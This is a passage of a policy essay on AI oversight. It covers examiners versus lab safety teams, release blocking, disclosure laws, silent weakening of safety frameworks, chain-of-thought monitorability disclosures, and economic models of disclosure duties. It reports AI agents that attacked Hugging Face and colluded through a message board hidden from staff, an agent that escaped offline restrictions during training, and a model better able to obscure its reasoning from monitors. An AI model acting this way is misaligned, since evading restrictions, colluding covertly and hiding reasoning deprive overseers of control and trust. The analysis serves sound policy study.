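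These results assume that the two searches are independent, which overstates how much the examiner adds. Faults that are hard for one team to find are often hard for another, especially if both use the same public benchmarks. An examiner that only repeats the lab's tests finds no new faults, though it may catch the lab lying about the results, a benefit the example leaves out. The examiner adds most by bringing knowledge that the lab lacks. CAISI's team did this with ChatGPT Agent by combining expertise in ordinary cybersecurity and AI agent security.

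The lab may also change its behaviour once an examiner is there. If it treats the examiner as a safety net and finds only 60% of the faults, the two together find 80%, the same share the lab used to find alone, so the public has paid for an examiner and is no safer. If the lab relaxes further and finds only 40%, 37 faults go unrepaired, which is worse than having no examiner. Brundage and colleagues expect the opposite effect: labs that anticipate a review will invest in stronger mitigations earlier. If the prospect of review raised the lab's own rate to 90%, fewer than 15 faults would remain unrepaired. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the examiner's findings have negative consequences for the lab.

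The 30% is the weakest number in the example, since automated researchers may already have made it too low. But even if outsiders could repair 90% of the faults they found, the examiner alone would leave 55, nearly twice as many as the lab alone would, because it can't repair faults it hasn't found.

### Blocking a release instead of repairing the model

So far the example assumes that a lab releases its model with whatever faults remain. But an examiner who can block a release can protect the public from a fault that nobody knows how to repair. This is the one clear way oversight can substitute for the labs' ability to repair faults.

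If 100 models each have one of the 100 faults, the examiner alone finds 50 faults. The engineers repair 15 of these, and the examiner blocks the models with the other 35. That leaves 50 faulty models on the market instead of the 85 there would be without blocking. The reduction is large, but 50 is still worse than the 28 that the lab alone would release.

If the examiner becomes as good as the lab at finding faults and finds 80, only 20 faulty models reach the public. That is fewer than with the lab alone, even though the engineers can still repair only 24 of the faults. The examiner makes up for the missing research by blocking the other 56 of the 100 models whose faults it found. If the lab keeps its researchers and works alongside the original examiner, 10 faulty models reach the public and the examiner blocks only nine. Once an examiner can block models, the public's safety from released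 models depends on how well the examiner finds faults, while the number of models the public gets to use depends on how well the lab repairs them.

A lab can also choose to hold back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If the lab in the example withheld every model it knew to be faulty, it too would let only 20 through. But the lab would lose revenue by doing so, while the examiner would not.

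A real frontier model has many faults, not just one, so blocking it also keeps its undiscovered faults away from the public. This makes blocking more effective than the example suggests. But an examiner who blocked every model with a known, unrepaired fault might never approve one, so somebody has to decide which faults are bad enough to block a model.

On 12 June 2026, the US government did something close to blocking two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by applying export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained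 a classifier that stops this technique in more than 99% of cases. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI independently tested the classifier before the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

For eighteen days the block served the same purpose as a repair, without anyone having to understand the fault first. It ended because Anthropic's staff produced a remedy. If nobody at the company had been able to produce one, the government would have had to choose between keeping the models off the market and letting them return with the fault.

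The block cut off every user, including the great majority who had no interest in attacking software. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it may have hindered some of the people who could help with the repair. The remedy has a lasting drawback too, because the new filter rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

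Such controls also carry political risks. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can impose them without set thresholds or published reasons, and could use them against a company whose model it considers "too woke". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the risk of another shutdown could hurt Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Clear legal limits would reduce these risks, and Congress is considering several proposals, including a bill drafted by Anthropic under which only a federal judge could halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Losing a model for eighteen days is worth it to avoid a catastrophe but hard to justify for a false alarm, and an examiner who can't repair anything will have to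 block more often than one who works with a capable lab.

Blocking a release also doesn't stop a lab from using the model for its own work, which is called internal deployment. OpenAI's own agents, not a customer's, attacked Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had been collaborating for months through a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. Models can cause trouble even earlier, during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An examiner who waits for a release can't prevent such incidents, and a block may make them more likely if the lab keeps using the model internally while it tries to fix it.

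### A perfect inspector, and an agency that becomes a lab

Two extreme cases help show the difference between finding faults and repairing them. In the first, a perfect inspector finds every fault in every model but cannot repair any, and the labs have closed their safety teams. In the example with invented numbers, the inspector lists all 100 faults, the engineers repair 30 with existing remedies, and 70 remain. The lab alone missed a fifth of the faults but left only 28 unrepaired.

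If the perfect inspector can also block releases, no faulty model reaches the public, but 70 of the 100 models are never released. The next hundred will probably be no better, because nobody has studied why the faults arise and the labs still train models the same way. The example doesn't show this because it starts with 100 faults every time, whereas good research should reduce the number that a new model starts with. To sell its models again, a company would have to hire people to work out how to pass the inspection. Strict inspection would therefore give labs a stronger reason to do safety research, and the research would be no less necessary.

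The other extreme is an agency that can do everything the lab can. To match what the lab achieves on its own, the agency would have to repair 72 of the 100 faults, for example by finding 85% of them and repairing 85% of those. It would need the access to training that only the lab now has, and the computing power and experienced researchers to retrain the model. It would also have to check that its repairs hadn't made the model worse at everything else, so it would need to care about the model's usefulness too.

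The premise about repair is true for this agency, and the company could close its safety team. But the agency would effectively be a lab, doing the same research under a different employer. The case for moving the research would also be weaker. The agency would have no shares to sell, so it would avoid the commercial bias that the argument began with, but it would be judging its own repairs, and its officials would have reputations to protect if a repair failed. Someone outside the agency would therefore have to check its work.

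## What disclosure laws require and what they reveal

A government that oversees AI labs without running its own depends heavily on what the labs tell it. The argument for replacing the labs' safety research with oversight assumes that disclosure and inspection together would give officials whatever the labs know. California, New York and the European Union now have rules that test the disclosure part of this assumption.

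California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), each of these companies must publish a safety framework stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include this summary in the system card, the report that labs already publish when they release a model.

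New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The state first adopted a tougher version, then amended it. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's content requirements are still slightly stricter than California's. California requires a lab's framework to describe how the lab "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the lab "handles" each one (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026).

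The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a lab to show that it complies with the AI Act. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how labs revise their safety frameworks, describes the Code's rules on those revisions. The table lists these rules and the main duties under the two American laws.

| Rules | What labs disclose | Who receives it | Deadline | Penalty |
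|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model; critical safety incidents; risks from internal use | The public; incidents and internal-use risks go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Framework changes within 30 days; model report by release; incidents within 15 days; internal-use risks normally every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same | The public; incidents and internal-use risks go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
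| EU Code (frameworks only) | Safety framework and every update, with a changelog | The EU AI Office | Updates within five business days | Fines under the AI Act |

New York requires a lab to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the lab can't wait until its own investigation ends. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

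The Californian law covers a narrow range of dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Most of the subjects that Strauss and colleagues found companies neglecting, such as medical uses and attachment to chatbots, would rarely meet this test. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which apparently hurt nobody physically, might not have to be reported. It would count only if the damage were enormous or the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

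The public won't see most of what labs report about incidents and internal use, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents.

### A promise, a result and a method

A lab can disclose what it promises to do, what it found, or how it investigated. Outsiders can check different things in each case.

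Google DeepMind has reported that the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, is "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", according to Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The company has also admitted that Argon is harder to monitor than its past models. An outsider can compare the two statements, but nobody can confirm the first without seeing the raw reasoning.

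Google DeepMind measures how "legible" a model's reasoning is by following a scale that Davies and Bearman recommend. An AI grader, calibrated against human ratings, scores the reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). The score measures only readability, so a model could get a 4 even if its written reasoning had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Other researchers can find out how reliable the scale is by trying it on an open-weight model.

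The company has said that it may give outsiders access to raw reasoning where this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Outsiders can check later whether it did, but because the promise says only "may", refusing access wouldn't break it.

Under SB 53, labs disclose mostly promises and results. A lab must describe its approach to testing and summarise its findings, but it doesn't have to give enough detail for anyone to repeat a test. Labs have decent reasons to withhold some of the detail. Competitors could train their own models on a model's raw reasoning, which also sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer.

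### What the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall came from not making promises that at least one competitor had already made.

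The scores measure whether a commitment appears in the text, not how well the company carries it out. A lab could do far more than it has written down, or less. The benchmark is also demanding for a young industry.

The individual gaps are more informative than the totals. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. On the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. An official who reads such a description learns that the lab has no settled remedy, but a disclosure law can't make the lab reveal one that doesn't exist yet.

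Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies avoided firm commitments on the most important decisions. They used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. Because this wording allows a lab to decide either way, outsiders can't use it to show that the lab broke a promise.

### How the promises change

Several of these companies have since revised their frameworks, so their scores apply to versions no longer in force. An official who wants to hold a lab to its framework has to notice when the framework changes. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how easy these changes are to notice.

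Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, except for three versions that could not be found. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, counting as a commitment any statement that the company will, or may, do something. A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. For example, changing "will" to "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

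Zhu then looked at how each company had explained the revision, for example in a changelog or a blog post. Zhu counted a change as announced if someone who read only this explanation would learn that this particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the company named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not what had happened to it. It was silent if the explanation didn't refer to it at all.

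This gives two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an explanation, and they contained 392 material changes. Companies had announced 140 of these, partly announced 134 and left 118 silent. The strict rate is therefore 64% and the lenient rate 30%. (The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no explanation for any of its revisions.)

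Which rate is more relevant depends on the reader. A partial announcement is useful to a journalist who only needs to know where to look, but not to a regulator who wants to know whether a safeguard has become weaker. Both rates fall, the strict one to 49% and the lenient one to 20%, if a whole section of a framework counts as announced once the company has announced any change in it.

Some of the unannounced changes were important. The first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outpaced its safety procedures. The second version instead required it to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's explanation. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Its next version kept only a discretionary clause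 about third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by an example, a doubling of the rate of AI progress in 2020–2024. It dropped the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Excluding newly added commitments, Zhu found 306 material changes across all twelve pairs, and 230 of them (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The frameworks didn't necessarily become weaker overall, because companies also added 173 commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to 48%. Zhu also classed as weakened any commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%. But an added commitment can be trivial and a removed one essential, so counting changes can't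 show whether the public is better protected.

Companies pointed to weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but they were less likely to say so when a commitment had become weaker. On the strict reading, they failed to identify 70% of the weakened, removed or relocated commitments, against 52% of the strengthened ones. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Zhu doesn't infer that companies intended to conceal anything. The people who write a changelog may just be keener to describe the new things they have built.

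A redline, a copy of a document with every edit marked, can show readers changes that a long explanation leaves out. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its largest revision, but someone who read all of them would still have missed or only half understood 58 of the 86 material changes. Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, and it did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Zhu traced one of those five revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose did not identify two of them. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter.

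The main weakness of the study is that AI models did much of the reading. A system based on Anthropic's Claude made the first pass through the documents. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries individually, spot-checked the rest, and later went back to every entry on which repeated runs disagreed. No other person coded the documents independently. Two more Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries, and Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced it, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

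Most of the disagreement was about the line between "announced" and "partly announced", so it affects the 64% more than the 30%, though it doesn't seem to affect either by much. On the sampled entries where this question arose, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, against 58% for Zhu's codes. It is awkward that every coder except Zhu was a product of one of the companies under study, but Anthropic's own revisions came out close to the average, and anyone can look up the quoted passages behind each code.

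There is also no sign yet that SB 53 has helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but that is far too few revisions to show whether the law had any effect. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification, and the EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, but neither requires a list of the changes. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. This would take them little work, since they know what they have edited.

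Zhu's study supports the case for outside checking. One researcher, using public documents and some help from AI, found changes that companies had not pointed out. But these were changes to documents, and finding a fault in a model takes more than carefully comparing two texts.

### What labs disclose about their models' reasoning

The chain of thought is a harder case because outsiders want to know about the model itself. OpenAI says it would probably have caught the activity behind the Hugging Face attack if it had been monitoring its agents' reasoning at the time. Such monitoring works only as long as models keep writing out reasoning that reflects what they are doing.

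In a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Davies and Bearman picked five indicators of whether such monitoring still works. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed about each by mid-October 2026.

| Indicator | What it would tell an outsider | Disclosure at all three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Whether the model still reasons in text, and whether it needs to | Partial |
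| Naturalness | Whether people can follow the text | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches the computation that produced the answer | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than by watching actions alone | Full |

No lab fully covers all five indicators, but Davies and Bearman think the whole set is feasible because at least one lab has reported on each. This is somewhat generous, since only uplift has been fully disclosed by any lab. Disclosures on the other four have been partial at best, often giving results for a single type of task or a summary in place of the data. The choice of indicators also rests on the judgement of a few people, who scored 21 candidates on a scale defined only at its end points.

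Faithfulness shows why a single published number wouldn't be enough. Written reasoning can mislead in three ways, and each needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Researchers can test for this by slipping a hint into the question and checking whether the reasoning admits to using it.
- The model may need to write something in order to think, although the words don't reflect the thinking. Here the test is to change the reasoning and see whether performance falls as it should.
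- The model may hide information in its exact choice of words. If rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning makes the model do worse, the wording was carrying something that a reader can't see.

No leading lab reports a full set of such tests. An outsider could not run them from published scores alone, because they require access to the model's raw reasoning and, for some tests, the ability to alter it.

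Even where all three labs disclose, outsiders can't easily compare them because the labs measure uplift with different tasks, conditions and metrics. A common test would solve this, but Davies and Bearman avoided prescribing one, partly because labs might train their models to do well on it. The test might then soon stop being informative. Outside experts had also advised Davies and Bearman to leave the choice of method to the labs.

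### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It could do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning, and it was much better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought. A model could use that control to obscure its reasoning when it detects monitoring.

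This disclosure was valuable as information because outsiders couldn't have established most of it themselves. They reacted quickly. Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Sam Altman about the model and called for a risk assessment. Within days, researchers at Redwood Research proposed that labs publish externally verified figures on how much a model can compute without readable steps in between.

OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman had argued that publishing such indicators would hurt the reputation of a lab that let monitorability decline, and they concede that in this case the harm may not have been enough to deter OpenAI. One release can't show that reputational pressure never works, and OpenAI may take more care over its next model because of the reaction to this one.

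Davies and Bearman also hope that disclosure will solve a coordination problem. Each lab may be reluctant to take on the burden of keeping its models' reasoning readable unless it knows that its competitors are doing the same, and published figures would reassure it. But the figures can also make a lab more reluctant. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its own most powerful models, and Google DeepMind has admitted that Argon is harder to monitor. A lab that reads these reports could reasonably conclude that its rivals aren't keeping their models' reasoning readable, and that it would be alone if it did.

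SB 53 would not have stopped the release either. A lab breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so releasing a model after a bad result is illegal only if the framework ruled it out. The law itself does not limit how hard a model may be to monitor. It also does not list monitorability among the things a lab must report, and Davies and Bearman describe the disclosures on it as voluntary. OpenAI would have had less to admit if it had measured less, and disclosure rules do little to remove this incentive not to test.

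OpenAI also disclosed the decline more clearly than its cause. According to media reports, Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. A government that wanted to reverse the decline would need to know the cause, but causes lie in a lab's design and training choices. Davies and Bearman consider these much less likely to become public because they are so commercially sensitive.

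### Disclosure without anyone to check it

SB 53 adds to the reputational case for disclosure by giving labs' safety promises some legal force. Before the law, a lab that ignored its own safety framework risked only criticism. Now California's Attorney General can sue a lab that fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A published framework and a system card are useful evidence in such a case.

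This gives a lab a reason to promise less. Zhu's figures provide no evidence that the law has had this effect so far, since 78% of changes weakened a commitment before it took effect and 72% did afterward. But there have been too few revisions to rule it out.

Published promises also help employees, who can compare them with what they see at work. SB 53 protects people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is strong, but the law does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR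 among those who can receive a protected report.

The whistleblower protection for safety staff also depends on labs employing safety researchers. If labs closed their safety teams because government had taken over the work, few of the people it covers would be left. Other employees would keep California's general whistleblower protection, but they would be less likely to recognise a misleading safety claim.

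The main objection to SB 53 is that nobody has to verify what labs publish. A lab must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it doesn't have to involve any. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full version for five years, but the law doesn't assign any official to read that version. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". Legislators dropped a proposal for independent audits starting in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature. The full duties apply only to labs with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty for each violation is at most 0.2% of such a lab's annual revenue.

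New York's final law also omits the audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In May 2026, a state senator introduced a bill to add third-party verification (New York State Senate, 2026).

Audits would make it harder for a lab to lie, but labs can also make honest mistakes. Under SB 53, a false statement is not a violation if the lab made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This is fair to the lab, but it leaves the error uncorrected. If a lab tests a model carefully, misses a dangerous behaviour and truthfully reports that it found none, it has complied with the law, and an official who relies on its report will miss the danger too.

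## The duty to test in drugs, chemicals and nuclear power

A disclosure law can reveal only what a company already knows, so officials who rely on disclosure need to know what makes companies look for faults. Economists have modelled how companies decide whether to look for faults in ordinary products since the 1980s, and several of their models imply that a duty to disclose makes companies look less. Regulators of drugs, chemicals and nuclear reactors have faced the same problem in practice.

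### Why silence can count against a seller

In the earliest models, sellers disclose quality voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that holds anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer should conclude that it is empty. Every seller with apples in the box therefore gains by stating the true number, even a monopolist who will never see the buyer again, so a disclosure law adds nothing to a law against lying.

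This depends on the strong assumptions that the seller knows the number of apples, that buyers know the seller knows, and that making a claim and checking it afterwards both cost nothing. Grossman contrasted such claims with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily verify because "best" is too vague. A lab's claim that its model is safe is more like the doctor's boast.

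Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a "persuasion game". An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker, such as a consumer or a regulator. The firm can withhold data but can't falsify them. If the regulator can tell when something is missing, she assumes the worst about it, so the firm does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom acknowledged that this assumes an extreme degree of verification, because the regulator must be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

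He also tried a version in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An official with a few days to read a lab's test results is in much the same position.

Real people are less suspicious of silence than the people in these models. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment using a simple disclosure game. Participants with private information revealed it only when it was favourable, as the theory predicts. But many of the participants who had to guess that information were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Officials who oversee AI labs will get little feedback of this kind, because most omissions never come to light.

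### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

In the apple example, the seller already knows what is in the box. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes instead that a firm has to pay to find out how much harm its product does. The cost differs from firm to firm, so some firms investigate and others don't. Consumers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or never investigated, so a firm with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

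The apple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every count from zero to 100 is equally likely and that half of all sellers have never counted. Buyers who reason correctly will expect about 41 apples in an unlabelled box, and any seller who has counted fewer than that will say nothing. If only a tenth of sellers haven't counted, buyers will expect about 24. If everyone has counted, buyers will again expect an unlabelled box to be empty. So making sure that companies test also makes their silence more informative.

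Polinsky and Shavell then asked what happens when the law requires firms to disclose what they know. They assumed that the state can find out, at least some of the time, what a firm knows, for example by issuing subpoenas. A firm that investigates and finds a high risk must now disclose it. A firm that doesn't investigate is better off than before, because consumers take its silence to mean that it doesn't know the risk, and assume that its product has average risk. Both changes make investigating less attractive, so firms learn less.

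The public may gain or lose overall, because it learns everything that firms know, but firms know less. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for when the gain outweighs the loss. They did find that firms probably investigate too little even without this effect, since customers get part of the benefit. If demand is linear, meaning that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

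An older model, in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), gives a sharper version of the result. Sellers can test their products for free, and a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, nobody believes a seller who publishes no results and claims not to have tested, so the seller might as well test and publish. A disclosure duty makes the claim believable, because a seller who had tested would have had to publish.

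Less testing isn't always bad. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who may withhold what they learn spend too much on gathering information, partly because some of it helps them strike a better bargain without making anything more valuable. He favoured requiring sellers to disclose what they find, which in his model removes the wasteful investigation. But the model assumes that buyer and seller are equally well informed before the seller investigates.

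Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a homeowner of ten years suspects that there is water beneath the foundations. A surveyor could find out, and an early repair would prevent further damage. But if the owner must show buyers the surveyor's report, the owner may prefer not to hire one and to let buyers assume the house is ordinary. A disclosure duty particularly discourages investigation by owners with good reason to expect bad news, who most need to investigate.

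Bar-Gill and Porat still found the duty better than voluntary disclosure in their basic model, but not in several extensions. The models' results differ largely because they are based on different assumptions.

| Model | What it assumes | Effect of a duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman | The seller knows the quality; lying is impossible and checking is free | None, since the seller discloses anyway |
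| Milgrom | The seller has the data; buyers can detect anything withheld | None, for the same reason |
| Matthews and Postlewaite | Testing is free | The seller may stop testing |
| Shavell | Investigating is costly; buyer and seller start equally informed | Less investigation, which is an improvement |
| Polinsky and Shavell | Investigating is costly; consumers can't tell ignorance from concealment | Less investigation; the public may gain or lose |
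| Bar-Gill and Porat | Investigating is costly; the seller has private suspicions | Some sellers who should investigate don't |

The last set of assumptions probably fits AI labs best. Testing a frontier model is expensive, outsiders can't see which tests a lab chose not to run, and the people who trained the model have a better idea than anyone else of where its faults might be.

### A test that costs $1 million

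An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A lab is considering a test that costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a fault. If the lab finds the fault and has to disclose it, repairs, lost sales and damage to its reputation cost $40 million. If it can repair the fault quietly, it pays $10 million. If the fault exists and nobody looks for it, the lab can expect to pay $25 million in liability later.

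Under a disclosure duty, the test costs the lab $9 million on average: $1 million for the test itself plus a 20% chance of losing $40 million. Without the duty, it costs $3 million. Not testing costs an average of $5 million, based on a 20% chance of losing $25 million. So the lab tests only if it can keep the result to itself. To get the lab to test under a disclosure duty, the law would have to add a penalty of more than $4 million for failing to test.

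If T is the cost of the test, p the chance of a fault, D the cost of disclosing it and U the liability for leaving it unfound, the smallest penalty that works is:

penalty = T + p × (D − U)

The table gives the lab's expected costs, in millions of dollars, for different values of p.

| Chance of a fault | Test, with duty | Test, without duty | No test | Penalty needed under the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
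| 5% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 6.0 | 12.5 | 8.5 |

Without a disclosure duty, a lab has more reason to test the more strongly it suspects a fault. A disclosure duty reverses this, as with the homeowner and the surveyor. The 5% row shows that when a fault is unlikely enough, the lab saves money by not testing, even if it could keep the result secret. The most catastrophic faults may well be of this kind.

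The penalty also has to allow for labs that don't get caught. If officials notice only a quarter of missing tests, the penalty must exceed $16 million instead of $4 million. To notice a missing test, officials would have to know which tests a competent lab would have run, which takes some expertise.

Legislators could also make disclosure less expensive for labs. If disclosing the fault cost less than $20 million, the lab would test even without the threat of a penalty, which is an argument for letting labs report some findings to officials in confidence. Bar-Gill and Porat suggest a related compromise for ordinary sales, in which the seller must disclose what it knows only after the contract is signed. This encourages more investigation than immediate disclosure does, but if a model is dangerous, the delay could cause harm.

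Legislators could also raise the lab's liability. If an undetected fault cost the lab more than $45 million, testing would be cheaper even under the disclosure duty. Polinsky and Shavell found that when firms must pay for all the harm they cause, even if they were careful, consumers no longer need to know the risks, and a legal duty to disclose makes no difference. But liability works this way only if the firm can pay, and no lab could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

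In Polinsky and Shavell's model, information only helps consumers decide what to buy. In the example, a company can also repair a fault it finds. The public then loses more when the duty discourages a test, because a repair protects even people who never hear about the fault.

The obvious solution is to require companies both to test and to disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much firms find out, it should also make them disclose it. But they doubt that regulators know enough to do this, and they give two examples of narrow testing rules. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. Mattress makers have to test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

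### Drugs: no trial, no sale

American law began requiring drug companies to test for safety after a disaster that a duty to disclose would not have prevented. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had checked the product's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, and no law required it to, so it had no test results showing the danger to disclose. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962 it also required them to show that the drug worked.

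Today a drug's maker designs and pays for its trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the rules. Before giving a new drug to people, the company must submit its laboratory and animal results and its trial plan to the FDA, which can stop the trial from starting. During the trials, the company must report any serious and unexpected harm to patients, as well as animal results that suggest a significant risk to people. At the end it submits its data, usually including individual patients' records, so that the agency's own statisticians and doctors can redo the analysis. Inspectors also visit some of the clinics to check that the records are genuine.

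The FDA thus imposes a disclosure duty much like those in the economic models, but companies can't escape it by staying ignorant. A company that doesn't run the trials can't sell the drug, and losing the sales of a successful medicine costs far more than any fine. In the invented example, the penalty for not testing would be a ban on sale, which would easily cost the company more than $4 million.

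A company has less incentive to test once it has permission to sell. Since 1992, the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, on condition that the maker completes a further trial afterwards. Some makers took years over these trials. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to require that the trial be under way before approval. An AI law that allowed a lab to release a model before finishing its safety tests would probably have the same problem.

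The duty to test hasn't removed the maker's bias either. The Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies favour the product even when their methods look sound. The FDA reduces this bias by commenting on the design of major trials before they begin, which makes it harder for a company to choose its measure of success after seeing the results.

### Chemicals: who has to justify the test

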